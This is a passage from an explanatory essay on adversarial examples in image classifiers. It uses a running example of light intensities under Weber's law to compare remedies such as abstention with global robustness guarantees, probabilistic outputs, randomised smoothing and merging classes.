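Experimenters could also collect pairs by asking people which pictures they can't tell apart, and penalise the network whenever its outputs for a pair differ. This training would need no true labels, because two indiscriminable pictures are adversarial Doppelgängers whenever the network classifies them differently. But a few thousand pairs would cover almost none of the possible changes to a picture, and the network might learn to be consistent only on those pairs.

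Where indiscriminability is transitive, designers can do better by discarding what people can't see before classifying, as in the program that names colours from cone responses alone. This fails for a quantity that follows Weber's law. Rounding each light's intensity to the nearest 10 makes 141 and 144 identical, but it also rounds 144.9 to 140 and 145.1 to 150. A classifier with a threshold between 140 and 150 then gives different labels to two lights that nobody could tell apart.

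### Declining to answer

In some applications, a classifier can decline to label an input near a decision boundary. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) build networks that abstain in this way and are guaranteed to be globally robust. A network is globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one.

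The network uses a limit on how fast its scores can change to determine when to abstain. In the example above, "cat" leads by 0.9, and closing that gap takes a change to the picture of at least 0.1. The network therefore answers "cat" if the designer requires a safe distance of 0.05, but abstains if the designer requires 0.2. During training, abstaining counts as an extra output that is never correct, which favors networks whose scores stay well separated around the training pictures.

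A classifier is globally robust at ε if it answers only inputs that are more than ε/2 from any decision boundary. The line between two inputs with different answers must cross a boundary, and each input is more than ε/2 from that boundary, so the two are more than ε apart.

The earlier classifier of lights, which abstains between 142 and 158, never gives opposite labels to an indiscriminable pair. It would keep this property with a slightly narrower gap, labelling lights "dim" up to 143 and "bright" from 157.3 (1.1 times 143). It would then abstain on 14.3% of the lights if their intensities were spread evenly.

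On a logarithmic scale, this is exactly global robustness with a distance of ln 1.1. For pictures, nobody has a scale on which indiscriminability corresponds to a fixed distance, so the guarantee covers norm balls and has the same gaps as any other norm certificate.

Abstaining makes the classifier of lights worse by Kamberov's definition. If "abstain" counts as a label, every light between 130 and about 173 has a Doppelgänger that gets a different response. That is 43% of the lights, up from 28.6% with a single cut at 150. But in each of these pairs, the classifier now answers for one light and abstains on the other, instead of giving two contrary answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after an abstention.

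If a person checks the input after an abstention, an attacker who causes one takes up a minute of that person's time, but an attacker who submits enough pictures could overwhelm the checkers. In a filter for illegal pictures, an abstention that lets a picture through is as bad as the wrong label. If a self-driving car's classifier abstains on a road sign, the car still has to do something as it approaches the sign.

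### Unfamiliar inputs

Kamberov's warning about labelling unfamiliar data "NA" applies whenever the training data include only part of an elementary set. Chains connect all the inputs in such a set, so at least one training input must then have a Doppelgänger outside the training data.

The problem is worst when the classifier recognises only exact copies of its training pictures. Changing one pixel by one brightness step would then turn any "cat" into "NA", so practically every training picture would be an adversarial Doppelgänger. The NA rule puts its extra boundaries right next to familiar inputs, whereas the abstaining classifier of lights puts them between the classes, far from typical members of either.

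A designer can reduce the problem by giving each training input's label to its Doppelgängers too. This moves the boundary of the "NA" region away from the training inputs, but the outermost of those Doppelgängers may have Doppelgängers of their own that still get "NA". The problem disappears only when each label covers a whole elementary set. If chains of Doppelgängers connect all pictures, every picture would need the same label. A classifier that reserves "NA" for pictures showing nothing recognisable would therefore still have some adversarial Doppelgängers at the edge of what it recognises.

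### Probabilities instead of labels

A classifier that reports probabilities can change its output gradually. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) proposes requiring this for decisions about people, such as whom to offer a loan. The classifier gives each person a probability for each outcome. The difference between two people's probabilities can't exceed a given measure of how different they are for the task, so similar people get similar probabilities.

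For the lights, the probability of "bright" could rise evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 0 at 100 to 1 at 200. The probabilities for two lights that the viewer can't tell apart would then differ by less than ln 1.1 / ln 2, or 13.8 percentage points. No rule can do much better, because the changes over the eight steps of the chain have to add up to 100 points.

Anyone who has a classifier and knows the neighbourhoods can also use the label shares that Kamberov defines, which are the fractions of a neighbourhood that receive each label. A classifier that calls lights above 150 bright gives lights of 141.4 and 154.2 different labels. Bright lights make up about 21% of the first light's neighbourhood and 67% of the second's, so the shares differ less sharply than the labels, but still considerably. Randomised smoothing does much the same for images, using copies of the image with random noise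 added in place of the neighbourhood.

Gradual outputs are enough when the action can also be gradual. A street lamp can brighten as daylight fades without a cutoff between light and dark, and a car can slow down in proportion to the chance that an object ahead is a person.

Turning the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions brings back the boundary. With a threshold of 50%, lights of 141 and 142 get opposite decisions, although their probabilities are 49.6% and 50.6%. Users can tell that both decisions were close, and so not to rely on either, only if they see the probabilities.

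Drawing the decision at random according to the probabilities gives the two lights almost equal chances, but it helps an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a picture has a 5% chance of getting past a filter on each independent attempt, 45 attempts give it a 90% chance of getting through at least once. Making one random draw and keeping it for every attempt prevents this, but the result is an ordinary classifier with a fixed boundary that the attacker can look for.

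### Merging classes

When a problem has more labels than elementary sets, another remedy is to use fewer labels. Replacing "tabby" and "Persian" with "cat" removes the inconsistency between Kamberov's two cat pictures. Merging labels can't create new adversarial Doppelgängers, because any two inputs with different labels after merging also had different labels before.

A designer who knew which inputs were indiscriminable could link any two labels that a classifier assigns to an indiscriminable pair, and then merge all linked labels. The resulting classifier would be regular, meaning that it gives indiscriminable inputs the same label. But links can form chains. If "tabby" is linked to "Persian cat", "Persian cat" to "Pekinese dog" and "Pekinese dog" to "cushion", all four become one label. If chains connect all the labels, the classifier ends up with a single label for every input.

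The links may also come from the classifier's mistakes. If a network labels a fire engine "toaster" after a change of one brightness step, merging the two labels into "fire engine or toaster" hides a fault that better training could fix. Merging makes sense only for classes that people also find hard to tell apart.

Robust accuracy tends to be higher with fewer labels. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best network on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, reaches 73.71%, while the best figure in *VanillaBench* for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, is 44.78%. This is weak evidence that merging labels helps, because CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per label.

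The main drawback of coarser labels is that they lose information. The owner of a cat flap only needs to know that the animal isn't a fox, but a vet may need to know the breed. If a picture can be tagged with every label that applies, the classifier doesn't have to choose between "tabby" and "Persian" for a cat that is both, but each tag still has its own boundary between yes and no.

A classifier can answer with a set of labels, which lets it keep the fine labels and merge them only where it has to. For the lights, it would answer {dim} up to 143, {dim, bright} between 143 and 157.3, and {bright} from 157.3. Some indiscriminable lights still get different answers, but those answers always share at least one label, so they never contradict each other. With more than two classes, this is more informative than abstaining. For the cat flap, an answer of {tabby, Persian} leaves the breed open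 but still rules out a fox.
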